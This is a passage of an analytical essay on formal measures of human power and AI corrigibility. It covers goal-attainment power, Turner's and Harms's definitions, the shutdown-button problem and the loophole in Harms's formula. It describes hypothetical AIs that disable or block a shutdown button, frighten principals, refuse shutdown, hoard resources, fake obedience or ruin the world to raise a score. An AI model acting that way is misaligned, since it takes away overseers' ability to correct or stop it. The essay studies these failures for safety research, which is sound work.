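The same preference can also favour taking a choice away. Suppose a switch has two positions, each of which satisfies one possible goal, and it goes to the position the person chooses 70% of the time. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(2 × 0.7²), or −0.03 bits. If the assistant jams the switch in one position, the person always gets one goal and never the other, and their power is log₂(1 + 0), or 0 bits. The jammed switch scores higher whenever the working switch's reliability is below about 71%. Channel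 capacity reverses this ranking, with 0.12 bits for the unreliable switch and zero for the jammed one. A ζ closer to 1 would lower the threshold toward 50%. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2 mainly for its symmetry, since someone who gets one of k outcomes at random then scores −log₂ k, while someone with complete control scores log₂ k. This symmetry is mathematically convenient, but it has no bearing on how unreliable a choice can become before a person would rather lose it.

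Heitzig and Potham also relate their measure to Klyubin's. They prove that for a single choice in which every possible outcome counts as a goal and the person makes no mistakes, goal-attainment power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as channel capacity. With a higher ζ, it is at least as large as a version of capacity that subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty remaining after the person has acted. They conjecture that similar results hold for sequences of choices. The inequality fails once the human model includes mistakes, because capacity does not account for them.

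Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures on 50,000 randomly generated choices with eight actions and five outcomes. Goal-attainment power averaged 1.23 bits and capacity 0.585. The rank correlation between them was 0.58, so roughly 79% of pairs were in the same order under both measures. The conditions favoured agreement, since every outcome was a goal and the simulated person always took the best action. Even then, an assistant that maximized one measure would often have chosen differently from one that maximized the other.

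### How many options to offer

Mistakes change what an assistant should do, and the clearest example is a menu. Suppose the assistant decides how many options k to offer, each option leads to a different outcome, and the person wants exactly one of them. The model of mistakes is the one in Myers and colleagues' proof, in which the probability of each choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its value. With a value of 1 for the option the person wants and 0 for the rest, they choose correctly with probability

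p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and their power is

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ p

Adding options raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance at

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For a person with β = 2, and with ζ = 2, the formula gives 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options offered | Person gets what they wanted | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
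| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 | 5.64 |

Channel capacity rises with every option added, so an assistant that maximized it would offer as many as it could. Effective empowerment has the same defect when the person is equally likely to want any of the k options. Their choices then spread evenly over the menu, and a mistaken choice determines the outcome as surely as a correct one, so the mutual information between choice and outcome is log₂ k however often they err.

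The recommended menu of six options is still rather long, and the person ends up with something they didn't want two times out of five. Whenever ζ is 2, whatever the value of β, the best menu is close to the size at which the person succeeds slightly more than half the time, because the formula scores moderately reliable access to many goals higher than very reliable access to a few. At β = 2, raising ζ to 3 shortens the menu to three options and raises the success rate to 79%. A designer would need some way to choose ζ, since the axioms require only that it exceed 1.

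The model of mistakes is also crude because it makes every wrong option equally tempting, whereas people find things more easily on a menu with good labels and sensible groups. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, so an assistant could raise a person's power by making a choice easier to understand. The model would then have to predict how much each improvement helps.

### Power over time and soft maximization

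So far the measure describes a single moment. To turn it into a long-term objective, Heitzig and Potham assign each future moment a cost, 2^(−ηP), where P is the power of everyone affected, combined so that the least powerful count most. With a single person and their inequality parameter set to 1, P is simply I. The assistant tries to raise

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ]

The sum runs over all moments u from the present t onward, and E is the average over possible futures. The factor γ_r discounts later moments, η sets how strongly the assistant avoids periods of low power, and ρ sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty about the total. When ρ is 1, the assistant can calculate L recursively from one step to the next.

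The shape of the cost matters most. With η = 1 and no discounting, a person with 2 bits of power at each of two moments has a cost of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. A person with 1 bit and then 3 has the same total power but a cost of 0.625, so the assistant favours keeping power steady. If the person has 0 bits at the first moment, the cost for that moment is 1. Costs cannot be negative, so even unlimited power at the second moment could not bring the total below 1, which is the total for a person with 1 bit at both moments. An assistant with this objective therefore has little reason to leave someone helpless now in return for great power later.

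This objective partly solves the problem of people who gather options and never use them. If each door locks behind whoever goes through it, entering a room still reduces the person's power from 2 bits to 0. But C depends on the assistant's own plan, so an assistant that planned to keep the person in the hallway forever would have to count all four rooms as unreachable. This gives it a reason to let them in eventually. It also gains by delaying, which is one reason the assistant in Heitzig and Potham's analysis asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command.

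Heitzig and Potham do not want the assistant to maximize even this objective all the way. They propose soft maximization, which means choosing higher-scoring actions more often instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. The probability of each action a is proportional to

2^(β_r × Q(a))

where Q(a) is the long-term power the assistant expects after a, in bits, and β_r is the degree of maximization. With β_r = 5, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely. One that scores a tenth of a bit higher is only 1.4 times as likely. At β_r = 0 the assistant acts at random, and as β_r grows without limit it always takes the top-scoring action.

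Their main reason is that they expect the measure to miss "some subtle but potentially important aspects of 'power'", which a full maximizer could drive to very bad values for small gains in the score. The world model may also contain errors that make some actions only seem to empower people. A lower β_r reduces the assistant's reliance on these doubtful estimates, but also makes the assistant more likely to take actions that it correctly expects to do harm. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham gave another reason, that some randomness lets the assistant explore and improve its world model.

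How much soft maximization protects against a flawed measure depends on the size of the error. If the flaw makes a useless action look a tenth of a bit better than a helpful one, a soft maximizer with β_r = 5 will still choose the helpful action about 41% of the time. If the flaw is worth 5 bits, the odds against the helpful action are about 34 million to one, and soft maximization offers almost no protection. The number of actions also matters. An assistant with one good action and a thousand others that are each one bit worse will take the good one only about 3% of the time.

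Heitzig and Potham found a related difficulty in a 2025 thought experiment. A robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, hands over the switches whose labels the person can read, and keeps the rest. Suppose some of the switches it keeps would destroy the world. A soft maximizer gives every action some probability, so there is a small chance that it will flip one of these. If later boxes contain a larger share of such switches, the robot should at some point stop opening boxes. A lower β_r makes that point come sooner, but it also makes the robot more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest a variant that plans as if β_r were low but acts with a higher value, so that the robot plans for more mistakes than it makes.

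### Computing the measure, and a test with a key and a door

In a small world where no state can recur, a program can compute all these quantities exactly by backward induction, starting from the final states and working back to the present. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose learning in two phases. In phase one, the program learns how an imperfectly rational person would act in pursuit of each possible goal. In phase two, it holds this human model fixed and learns how attainable each goal is and what the assistant should do. It must learn these two together because each depends on the other. Heitzig and Potham expect phase one to converge reliably but are less certain about phase two.

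They tried the method in one small gridworld. A simulated person wants to reach a green square but cannot open the locked door in the way. The robot does not know about the green square and treats every open cell as a possible goal. It learned by trial and error, keeping a table of each action's estimated value, with ζ = 2, η = 1.1, both discount factors at 0.99, and β_r rising to 5 during training. In all five training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

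The experiment shows that the objective can produce a sequence of helpful steps without rewards for individual steps or knowledge of the goal. It does not show that goal-attainment power works better than a simpler measure. Heitzig and Potham report no comparison, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant had already learned to open a door by counting reachable squares. Putting a board of useless switches next to the door would have better tested whether the two measures lead to different behavior. The simulated person also behaved as the human model predicted, so the experiment could not show what happens when the model is wrong. The 2026 paper adds proofs but no experiments.

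### Dependence on the human model and the list of goals

The menu formula's results depend heavily on the human model. Heitzig and Potham suggest that if people typically err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, β probably lies between 3 and 7. With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options when β is 3 and about 1,100 when β is 7. An assistant that believes β is 4 when it is really 2 will offer 54 options and calculate that the person has 3.8 bits of power. The person will actually pick the option they want only 12% of the time and have −0.31 bits of power, whereas six options would have given them 1.09 bits.

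The human model isn't always unique either. Heitzig and Potham describe a world with only two states, one goal and no assistant, in which the equations for the person's behaviour have three solutions at some values of β. At β of about 0.275, the person takes the better action 52%, 59% or 72% of the time, depending on the solution. All three are self-consistent because someone who expects to choose badly later has less reason to choose well now. The model also includes at least one deliberately unrealistic assumption, that people expect the assistant to take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this to encourage the assistant to make commitments. Replacing the human model with the most accurate one available would therefore remove some of the incentives the designers intended.

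Another problem is that someone has to decide what counts as one goal. If the list contains eight kinds of tea and one medicine, sure access to the teas alone is worth 3 bits and sure access to the medicine alone is worth none. Goals can also overlap, so a single state that satisfies eight of them gives a person 3 bits even if they could do nothing to bring it about or avoid it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a similar objection to another measure, the reward an agent could expect if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. An agent scores highly on that measure in a place where rewards arrive whatever it does, even though it controls nothing.

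Heitzig and Potham recognize that a badly chosen or manipulated list of goals would distort the measure. They offer an alternative that needs no list because every state of the world model is a goal, but this makes every arrangement of dust a goal too. For someone who makes no mistakes, the board of useless switches would again score higher than the working doors, because each of its 512 possible histories would count as something they might want. In 2025 they had considered single-state goals implausibly specific and noted that the measure would then behave badly whenever the world model became more detailed. They also mention a compromise in which the assistant gives each goal a weight and updates the weights as it learns about the person. This would make arrangements of dust count for less, but the assistant would again have to work out what people want.

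These choices become more dangerous if the optimizer can influence them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximizes goal-attainment power can game the choice of goals, and that their guarantees hold for real people only as far as the human model is accurate. An assistant can increase the score without doing anything for the person by raising its estimate of β or by dividing an easy goal into several. Heitzig and Potham also warn that "convenient" but inaccurate world models and goal sets could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. Both of their papers call for thorough, independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail. They want those tests to cover how the world model is trained, how finely it divides the world and who chooses the goals, as well as the formula.

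## Defining corrigibility as the power of the principal

An assistant could give its principal control over every door in a building and still ignore every attempt to reprogram it. The measures described so far would count reprogramming the assistant as just one more thing the principal cannot do. Corrigibility depends on the principal's power over the AI itself, and the researchers Alex Turner and Max Harms have tried to define it in those terms.

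### Power to change the AI's policy

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, measures how much a person can affect which policy an AI will have later. With π_H for the person's policy at the present time t and π_AI for the AI's policy at a later time n, the measure is

Corrigibility = max over p(π_H) of I(π_H at t; π_AI at n | current state, current AI policy)

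This is a channel capacity like Klyubin's, with whole policies in place of actions and states. The maximum covers only policies the person could think of and carry out. Suppose a terminal lets someone leave the AI's policy alone or replace it with any of three others. The AI could then end up with any of four policies, so it scores 2 bits. If the terminal accepts only one replacement, the score is 1 bit. If the AI disables the terminal before anyone can use it, the score is zero.

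A robot that jumps left whenever the person jumps left would score well on Salge and Polani's transfer empowerment. It would score poorly on Turner's measure because its policy of copying the person never changes.

Turner illustrates the measure with a person and an AI who are deciding whether to paint a room red or blue. The person can reprogram the AI through a terminal. The AI can disable the terminal, argue for a colour, override the person with some probability, or force a colour. For almost any reward that depends only on the state of the room, the AI does best by forcing one colour, which makes it minimally corrigible. Arguing doesn't reduce the AI's corrigibility, because the person can ignore the argument. Manipulation reduces it, but only because the example's rules make manipulation override the person's choice. A commenter objected that nobody has a complete list of manipulative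 actions for the real world, and that an AI could use any that the designers left out.

Turner replied that the measure was not meant as a solution, and the essay calls it "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against." An AI scores well if it kills the person just before making the change they asked for. It also scores well if it reliably adopts the opposite of the policy they chose, because mutual information doesn't measure whether the change was the one they intended. It can raise its score with trivial changes, or by accepting changes to how it would behave in situations that will never arise.

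Other commenters found further problems. If there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones, a person who can install any bad policy but no good one has about 166 bits of control, while a person who can install any good policy but no bad one has only about 100. Another commenter imagined a person locked in a room with a computer that gives full control of the AI to anyone who types the password. As with Cannell's cryptocurrency keys, the measure may count typing the right characters as an option even though the person doesn't know them. Turner's restriction to policies the person could think of should exclude such cases, but the commenter doubted that anyone could draw that line precisely.

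### Comparing what people can attain with the AI on and off

One commenter preferred another of Turner's ideas, non-obstruction, which takes goals into account. For each goal P in some set, let V_P(on) be the payoff a person can expect if they pursue P with the AI running, and V_P(off) the payoff they can expect if they never turn it on. The AI is non-obstructive for that set if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in the set

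In Turner's example, a person without the AI can choose between donuts and dogs. Once turned on, the AI brings pancakes whatever the person does. This suits people who like pancakes best but obstructs everyone else. An AI that always brought dogs would obstruct anyone who preferred donuts. To avoid obstructing any of these people, the AI has to let the outcome depend on what the person does.

Turner argues that the main reason to want corrigibility is that it helps make an AI non-obstructive, meaning that the AI will not leave people worse off, whichever goals turn out to be theirs. People need this because they cannot state their goals exactly. If they can correct the AI, they can usually stop it from leaving them worse off, unless it acts too fast for them. An AI can also be non-obstructive without being corrigible. For example, if it went into hiding, replaced the energy it had used and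 later destroyed itself, people could not correct it but would be no worse off.

The condition applies to every goal separately, so it rules out some trades that goal-attainment power allows. For example, it rules out jamming an unreliable switch in one position, because anyone who wanted the other position would be worse off. But the condition depends on its baseline. If a different AI would soon have killed everyone, an AI that kills them first does not count as obstructing anyone.

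Turner offers non-obstruction as a way to think about AI systems, not something for them to compute, because nobody can write down how people would act under every possible goal. Carey and Everitt (2023) later analysed non-obstruction formally in *Human Control*, together with a variant of corrigibility they call shutdown instructability. They prove that a shutdown-instructable AI shuts down when it should, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user.

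### Corrigibility as the only goal

Turner values corrigibility for what it lets people achieve, whereas Max Harms proposes making it the AI's entire purpose. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) introduces his series of essays on this proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, but he developed CAST independently. He defines a corrigible AI as one that robustly acts to give its principal the power to fix flaws in its design, thinking and actions, including the consequences of those actions. He expects this aim to produce obedience, honesty, caution and willingness to shut down.

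The argument for a single goal starts from a problem that MIRI researchers posed in 2015. They wanted an AI that works on a task such as making paperclips, but shuts down when people press a button. Suppose the AI scores one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and 100 points for shutting down if somebody does. If it can make trillions of paperclips, it gains by stopping people from pressing the button, for example by encasing it in concrete. If it can make only a few, it gains by pressing the button itself or frightening someone into pressing it.

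The researchers tried to fix this with utility indifference, which adjusts the scores so that the AI expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Such an AI has no reason to interfere with someone pressing the button, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button or to build successors that respect it.

Harms thinks the mistake was to give the AI a goal of its own and then try to add a shutdown button. A CAST agent makes paperclips only because its principal has asked for them, and it stops when the principal says so, because following both orders keeps the principal in control. An AI with several goals must weigh them against each other. Harms gives an example in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), a podcast discussion with Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher. A user says they are developing a vaccine and asks for help setting up a laboratory that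 could also produce a bioweapon. An AI trained to be both helpful and harmless has to decide for itself which matters more, whereas a corrigible AI would refer the question to its principal, here the company that built it.

*Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), a reply to Harms, recommends reducing the concept to a bare minimum and solving that first. It points out that Harms describes corrigibility partly through a long list of properties, without settling whether the list is complete or how to trade the properties off. McCluskey, in *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal*, supports Harms's proposal but sees it mainly as a way to gain time during a dangerous period.

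### From values to actions to outcomes

To turn this idea into a measure, Harms draws a causal graph. In it, a person's values influence their actions, which influence a part of the world called the domain. Values can also influence the domain without any deliberate action, for instance if an AI reads the person's body language. The environment, which includes the AI, influences the values, the actions and the domain.

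The person's power in an environment x is

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn independently from a fixed distribution Q. Each assigns a number to every outcome.

- The outcome d occurs when the person chooses their action according to v, while everything else about them, such as their body language, reflects v′.
- The outcome d′ occurs when their action reflects v′ as well.

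The formula scores both outcomes by v, so the difference is how much higher the outcome scores when the principal acts on v than when they act on unrelated values. Q gives more weight to simple values. It does not depend on what the principal actually wants, because otherwise the AI could raise the score by making the principal's values more random.

Harms illustrates the formula with Queen Alice, whose domain is her diet. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants are incompetent and bring what she ordered only 70% of the time, and each of the other two foods 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability

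0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645

and cake or broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. Her average meal is worth

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5

If she ordered according to random values instead, each food would be equally likely, and her average meal would be worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. Harms calls this local power, meaning her power given her particular values. The full formula averages over all the values in Q.

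If the servants always bring what Alice orders, the value of her average meal rises to 70 and her power to about 57 (Harms rounds it down to 56). Now suppose they learn to read her body language and always serve her favourite food, whatever she orders. Alice eats pizza every day, but her power is zero. In the formula, her body language reflects the random values v′, so the servants bring the food that is best under v′ regardless of her order, and both averages are 13.3.

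| Situation | Average value of the meal Alice really gets | Alice's power |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent servants | 44.5 | 31.2 |
| Obedient servants | 70 | 56.7 |
| Servants who read her mind and ignore her orders | 80 | 0 |
| Obedient servants, but an AI forces her to order pizza | 80 | 0 |

A reader asked why the AI wouldn't push its principal toward orders that are easy to fill, and the last row covers this case. If Alice orders pizza whatever her values are, d and d′ are both pizza, so the difference between them is zero. She has power only if her orders depend on her values and her meals depend on her orders.

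Other measures would rate the mind-reading servants more favourably. The servants obstruct none of Alice's possible tastes. If her body language counts as part of her behaviour, she can also reach any of three goals with certainty, which gives her log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of goal-attainment power. Harms's measure gives them zero because Alice cannot correct them. If they misread her one day and bring broccoli, ordering pizza will not help. Similarly, a powerful AI that was sure it knew what its principal wanted would have no reason to stop when told to, so zero is the right score for a definition of corrigibility. But a principal served by an AI with Harms's objective would have to give more instructions than one served by an AI that acted on good guesses.

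Harms scores an AI's policy by taking the power the principal is expected to have under it and subtracting the power the principal would have under a null policy, in which the AI does nothing. Harms then multiplies the difference by a factor that penalizes changes to the principal's values.

### How the formula handles a shutdown request

Harms applies the measure to a three-step version of the shutdown problem, in which the AI acts, perhaps by disabling the button, then the principal acts, and then the AI responds. Suppose the principal wants the AI either off or running, with equal probability under Q, and values the outcome they want at 100 and the other at −100. If the AI waits and then obeys, the principal always gets what they want, worth 100. An order based on random values would be right half the time and worth zero on average, so the principal's power is the difference, 100.

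| What the AI does | Principal's power |
|---|---|
| Keeps the button working and obeys | 100 |
| Disables the button and keeps running | 0 |
| Shuts down before the principal can act | 0 |
| Scares half the principals who want it off into leaving it on, then obeys | 50 |
| Scares all of them into leaving it on, then obeys | 0 |

These scores do not depend on how likely the principal is to want the AI off. Even if the AI is almost certain that they do, it scores zero by shutting down before the order, since the principal's action then has no effect. It scores higher by waiting for the order and following it. Unlike utility indifference, this objective also gives the AI a reason to make the order easier to give, for example by repairing the button or helping the principal put their wishes into words.

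The analysis covers a single decision and leaves out the useful work that the AI was supposed to do before anyone shut it down. Harms has also since abandoned the formula because of a flaw that this example does not reveal. To include the AI's work, Harms has to let the principal act many times, with values that may change. The simplest extension averages the principal's power over all moments, which undermines the result because shutting down obeys the principal today but leaves them without a capable servant tomorrow. The formula draws tomorrow's values afresh from Q, so evidence that the principal will still want the AI off cannot change the calculation. The AI might therefore refuse to shut down. It might also refuse to spend resources in case a later version of the principal wants them, much as an AI that maximizes empowerment might favour saving money forever.

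Harms suggested giving most of the weight to the present moment, which the AI would have to identify from clocks, memories and other evidence. This removes most of the conflict with later versions of the principal, but he had not worked out the details and presented the idea as a starting point. He also thought the formula would take too much computation to use at scale, and he trusted people to recognize incorrigible behaviour in concrete cases more than he trusted any approximation of the equation.

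### From a formula to training

In 2025 Harms joined Ram Potham, Heitzig's co-author on goal-attainment power, to plan how researchers might train a language model in this way. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose four phases:

1. Compare training methods, including imitation of selected examples, feedback from people or other models, and reinforcement learning with a formal measure as the reward.
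2. Repeat the successful methods on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to see whether corrigibility survives as models grow.
3. Have a principal tell the model how to treat other users, then give it a conflicting order and check that the new order takes priority.
4. Try to make the model resist changes, fake obedience or gradually take control from its principal.

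They worry that language models already associate the word "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and with balancing many people's interests, so they replace it with an invented word, "anapartistic," which they define with examples. In one example of anapartistic behavior, an agent finds a refrigerator door open, closes it because spoilage would be hard to undo, and tells the principal in case they had left it open on purpose. An agent that is told to throw away all the food in the pantry but gives the unexpired cans to a food bank is not anapartistic, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's power.

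In another example, the principal orders a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms also label this not anapartistic. By design, a purely corrigible AI is as good or as bad as its principal, and Harms calls it "extremely vulnerable to misuse." The agenda therefore includes certified principals, audits, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. If developers trained those limits into the AI, it would have a second goal that could conflict with corrigibility, which CAST was supposed to avoid. They would therefore have to impose the limits from outside, for example with a separate system that blocks dangerous requests.

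The agenda contains no results, and essentially no empirical work had followed from CAST by October 2025, when Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he was looking for collaborators. The nearest experiments test a different approach. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts an ordinary goal into one that gives the AI no reason to avoid shutdown or changes to its goal. Training rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates, so the AI gains nothing by actually rejecting them. Hudson tried this in simple navigation puzzles and on language models that write code. According to Hudson's summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the trained systems accepted shutdown and new goals and still performed well when nobody changed them.

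This evidence is better than CAST's, but it supports a more modest property. Hudson's definition requires only that a corrigible goal not reward the AI for avoiding correction. Harms's view of corrigibility centrally includes the AI having a reason to look for its own flaws and report them, which Hudson's definition doesn't require.

### The case against

In their debate, Gillen and Harms agree that nobody should build superintelligent AI with present methods. Both would also rather aim for corrigibility than for human values, because a corrigible AI would let people correct a mistake. They disagree about whether aiming for corrigibility helps when developers train an AI by trial and error without understanding how it works.

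Harms hopes that an almost corrigible AI might report its flaw and let people fix it, and that after many such repairs it could become fully corrigible. He compared this gradual correction to a ball rolling into a basin, an image he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. An AI trained to love human values that gets them slightly wrong may instead defend its mistake.

Gillen considers this poor engineering. Engineers can usually find the faulty part in a grinding engine, then run the engine to check the repair. With an AI, developers may add training examples until the bad behaviour disappears without knowing whether they have removed its cause or only hidden it. The fix isn't really tested until the AI has far more power than it had in training, when a mistake may be irreversible. Harms accepts much of this. He told Doom Debates that his estimate of the chance of catastrophe would not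 change even if every leading company adopted corrigibility as its target, because so many other problems would remain.

Gillen also questions whether corrigibility is simple in the way the proposal needs. Harms argues that a simple idea is easier to train into an AI than the whole of human values. But training favors some solutions over others, and an idea that seems simple to a person may not be the one that training produces. Harms replies that corrigibility is at least much simpler than moral philosophy, and that even simpler targets, such as making as many diamonds as possible, are plainly dangerous. This reply supports corrigibility as the best available choice but does not show that training would produce it.

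In notes for the debate, Gillen also writes that "corrigibility" may cover many different ideas. Harms agrees that this is an open question and suggests testing it by asking many people and AI systems what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations and seeing whether they agree. The test would cost little compared with training a model. But agreement would be only weak evidence for CAST, since people can agree about familiar cases and still disagree about the strange ones that a very powerful AI would create.

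Before the debate, Gillen had already persuaded Harms that the image of the basin was misleading. A ball on a smooth slope moves a little at a time, but a small change to an AI's parameters can produce a large change in its behaviour. A nearly corrigible system may also have a very different internal design from a fully corrigible one, so the next improvement could require building something almost entirely new. Harms still thinks that a near miss at corrigibility would be easier to recover from than a near miss at human values. But recovery would depend on engineers being able to make a small, predictable improvement at each step, and he knows of no method that guarantees they can.

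## A loophole in the principal-power formula

Harms published his formula for the principal's power in 2024 with a warning that it was certainly wrong somewhere. In 2025, while working through a toy problem at a reader's request, he found the error, which meant that an AI maximizing the formula would do best by ruining the world.

The formula takes the outcome's average score under a randomly drawn value system v when the person's order reflects v. It then subtracts a baseline, the average score under v when the order reflects a separately drawn value system, v′. In both averages, the person's real values are v′, which a capable AI might read from their body language. Harms's argument assumes that an order reveals exactly which values produced it and that the AI can bring about any outcome.

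### Three value systems and a ruined world

Suppose there are three equally likely value systems. Each gives 1 to its own favourite outcome, 0 to the favourites of the other two, and −1 to a ruined world.

An obedient AI always delivers what the person orders. In the first average the order reflects v, so the outcome is worth 1. In the baseline the order reflects v′, which is the same as v only a third of the time, so the outcome is worth 1/3 on average. The obedient AI scores

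1 − 1/3 = 2/3

Another AI compares the order with the person's real values. If they match, it ruins the world, and if they don't, it obeys. In the first average they match by chance a third of the time, so the outcome is worth (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −1) = 1/3. In the baseline they always match, so the outcome is always worth −1. This AI scores

1/3 − (−1) = 4/3

That is twice the score for obedience. Real people mostly order what they want, so this AI would ruin the world almost every time and obey only people who ordered something they didn't want.

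This happens because the formula subtracts the baseline. Ruining the world on a match lowers the first average by 2/3, but it lowers the baseline by 4/3, so the score rises. The gain grows as the ruined world gets worse. If every value system rates it −10 instead of −1, the destructive AI scores about 7.3, while the obedient one still scores 2/3. Adding value systems shrinks the drop in the first average, because chance matches become rarer. With a hundred value systems and ruin rated −1 again, the first average falls only from 1 to 0.98. Harms concluded that the AI would seek out whatever beings with typical values find repellent, possibly including torture.

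The rest of his corrigibility score does not fix this. It subtracts the power the principal would have under the null policy, which is the same for both AIs. It also penalizes changes to the principal's values, but the destructive AI does not change those values and acts only after hearing the order.

Harms included the baseline so that a score of zero would mean powerlessness, as it does for Queen Alice when her servants ignore her orders. The AI cannot see v in the baseline, but it can still choose an outcome that v probably ranks very low, because some outcomes are terrible under nearly all values. Harms had thought the baseline was safe because an AI that cannot see v cannot aim for whatever v ranks lowest. His shutdown example contained no outcome that was terrible under nearly all values, because the AI ended up either on or off and the two possible principals had opposite preferences.

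None of Harms's readers had reported the problem, and as far as he knows, no other MIRI researcher had checked the formula seriously. One commenter suggested publishing broken proposals of this kind with the flaw hidden, so that readers could practise finding it.

### Testing the repairs

The simpler of the two repairs Harms considered drops the baseline and keeps only the first average. Obedience then scores 1, and causing ruin on a match scores 1/3. Servants who read the principal's mind and ignore the order also score 1/3, so listening to orders still scores higher.

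Without a baseline, though, the AI scores higher by making the world better according to typical values, whatever the person has said. Suppose an order is too vague to show which of the three outcomes the person wants. The AI could guess, or it could gather resources for itself, which every value system rates at 0.5 because the resources might later serve it. Guessing is worth 1/3 on average, so the AI does better by gathering resources. The original formula scores both choices at zero, because neither depends on the order. Harms worries that an AI with the repaired formula would accumulate power until the person made their wishes clear, though it would at least have a reason to help them do so.

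His other repair keeps the baseline but gives the person's real values there a separate draw, v\*:

power\* = E[v(outcome | order from v, real values v′)] − E[v(outcome | order from v′, real values v\*)]

Orders now match real values equally often in both averages, so the harm from ruining the world cancels out. The obedient AI still scores 2/3. For the destructive AI, the baseline is (1/3 × −1) + (2/3 × 1/3) = −1/9, which gives a score of 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. The obedient AI scores higher, but only because the destructive AI follows fewer orders. The destructive AI's score stays at 4/9 no matter how bad the ruined world is, and with a hundred value systems the gap between the two AIs shrinks to about 0.01.

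Harms objects that this version is more complicated, doesn't seem to capture what power means, and still contains the minus sign. The minus sign matters because the AI can raise its score by lowering the baseline. Suppose the AI in the example can fulfil an order in a spiteful way that is worth 0.9 to the value system behind the order and −1 to each of the other two, so that the principal gets slightly less than they asked for and anyone with different values suffers. The baseline drops to (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × −1), or about −0.37, and the score rises to 0.9 − (−0.37), or about 1.27. Harms had noticed in 2024 that his original formula could reward an AI for making each value system's ideal world worse for the others, but he wasn't sure how much to worry about it.

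Commenters also proposed repairs. One suggested subtracting only half the baseline and expected this to prevent ruin, though it would not stop the AI from gathering resources for the user. But if the rest of Harms's formula stays the same, obedience and ruin score equally in the three-value example, and ruin scores higher if the ruined world's value is below −1.

| Formula | Obeys | Ruins the world on a match, otherwise obeys | Obeys spitefully |
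|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| No baseline | 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Extra counterfactual | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| Half the baseline | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.08 |

The same commenter also suggested a floor, so that the formula would subtract the baseline or the value of the outcome when nobody acts, whichever is larger. If inaction is worth 0 to everyone, ruin scores 1/3 and obedience 2/3. The proposal doesn't specify whose inaction counts. The floor is fixed if it depends on the AI's inaction, but if it depends on the person's, the AI can also ruin the world whenever the person does nothing, which removes the floor and brings the score for ruin back to 4/3.

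Another commenter was willing to drop the baseline if Harms's fixed distribution of values was replaced with a learned estimate of the short-term goals people might have. A good estimate would help the AI guess more accurately what vague orders mean. But Harms had fixed the distribution in advance so that an AI could not raise its score by influencing people's values, and an estimate that kept updating as people changed would bring back that risk.

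Harms abandoned the formula, keeping it only as a warning, and added a note to *0. CAST* that his attempt at formalization had "failed catastrophically." This seems right, because the only repair in the table that puts obedience first is dropping the baseline, and that can reward an AI for gathering power without permission, which a definition of corrigibility ought to rule out. Losing the formula matters less for training on examples of corrigible behaviour, which Harms already preferred, than for reinforcement learning with a formal measure as the reward, which he and Potham had listed among the methods to test.

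### The basin and the limits of testing

Harms withdrew two other claims at the same time, both about whether developers could gradually repair a nearly corrigible AI. One was the image of an "attractor basin", which Gillen had persuaded him was misleading. Christiano had originally reasoned that even an AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences would know that the overseer wanted that idea to improve, so it would help to improve it. But Harms's plan allows for large, deliberate redesigns as well as small adjustments, and he now thinks any large change could throw the AI out of the basin.

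A commenter replied that developers would just have to make sure the AI landed in the basin again after a large change. Another asked how anyone could tell whether it had. The first commenter also worried that flattering the overseer might earn slightly more reward than being corrigible, in which case ordinary training would steadily push the AI out of the basin.

Harms's other retraction concerns feedback. He now expects developers to run out of visible flaws to fix long before an AI is corrigible enough to stay that way in unfamiliar conditions. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) explains why with the example of a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, which are easy to fix. Once those are fixed, the tests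 reveal nothing more, and the ship's safety depends on calculating how hard waves can hit and how fast parts corrode. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a system will behave once it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about its own goals.

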